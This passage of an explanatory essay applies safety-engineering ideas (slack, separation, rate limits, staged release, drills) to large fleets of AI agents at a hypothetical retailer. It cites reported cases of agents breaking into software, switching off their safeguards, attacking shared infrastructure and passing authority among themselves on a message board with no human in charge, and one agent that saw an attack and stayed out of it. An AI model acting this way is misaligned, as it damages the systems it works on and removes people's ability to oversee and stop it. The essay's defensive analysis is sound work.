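On an aircraft carrier, authority returns to the formal hierarchy once the rush is over. The message board had no person in charge, so authority passed from agent to agent and never returned to a human. METR also quotes an agent that recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. The Navy would expect a sailor who saw a danger during a landing to stop the landing rather than just leave the deck.

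A refund department is unlikely to see anything so dramatic, because the retailer doesn't ask its agents to break into software or switch off their safeguards. In OpenAI's early experiments, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the same test used the instructions and software from its customer products. But the retailer does have shared services and shared mistakes, which are common.

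### Loosening the coupling

The retailer can add **slack** by holding every automatic price change for 30 minutes. If someone notices the $6 kettle after 20 minutes, no customer will have seen the price. But every price will then be half an hour out of date, which hurts the retailer when a rival starts a sale. Sagan's third objection applies too, since a manager who trusts the delay to catch errors may let the agents change prices more often.

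**Separation** limits how far a fault can spread. On one service, 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs that could exchange messages. Splitting them into 12 groups of 100, each with its own service and logins, reduces this to 59,400 pairs, and a bad message can reach at most 99 other agents. OpenAI took this approach when it removed the shared login, restricted network access and isolated agents more strictly. But someone has to maintain 12 services, and useful warnings can't cross the boundaries. Separation also doesn't prevent errors that the agents share from the start, because 12 groups of the same model may all misread the same paper.

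A **rate limit** gives people time to react without delaying every action. If the pricing agents may change 1,000 prices an hour, a fault noticed after half an hour affects at most 500 products instead of all 50,000. But a genuine sale across the whole catalogue would take 50 hours to apply. The sales team will ask for an exemption, and a faulty agent could use it too. At OpenAI, a limit on entries in the shared store would probably have hampered the agents, which split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. It might also have drawn attention to the traffic before the store collapsed on 4 July.

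With **staged release**, the retailer would start a new version on a few agents and add more if nothing goes wrong. If one agent in 500 misbehaves, a trial with 100 agents has an 18% chance of including one, while a trial with 1,000 has an 86% chance. The trial delays the benefits of the new version, and it can miss problems that appear only when many agents interact. A hundred agents might never have built the message board, because an agent has to find others before it can join them. Each stage should therefore run long enough for staff to check both the agents' individual results and their effects on each other.

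These measures don't help much if nobody has practised using them. In a **rehearsal**, the retailer could plant a harmless false price and time how long staff take to notice it, find the person authorised to stop the agents and confirm that every copy has stopped. This takes staff time and interrupts refunds, and a drill can cause an accident. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live US missile-warning system and appeared to show a massive Soviet attack. The retailer should label its planted price so that the agents can't sell at it, and tell the risk office beforehand. It shouldn't tell the night-shift deputy, because the drill has to test whether the deputy would act without warning.
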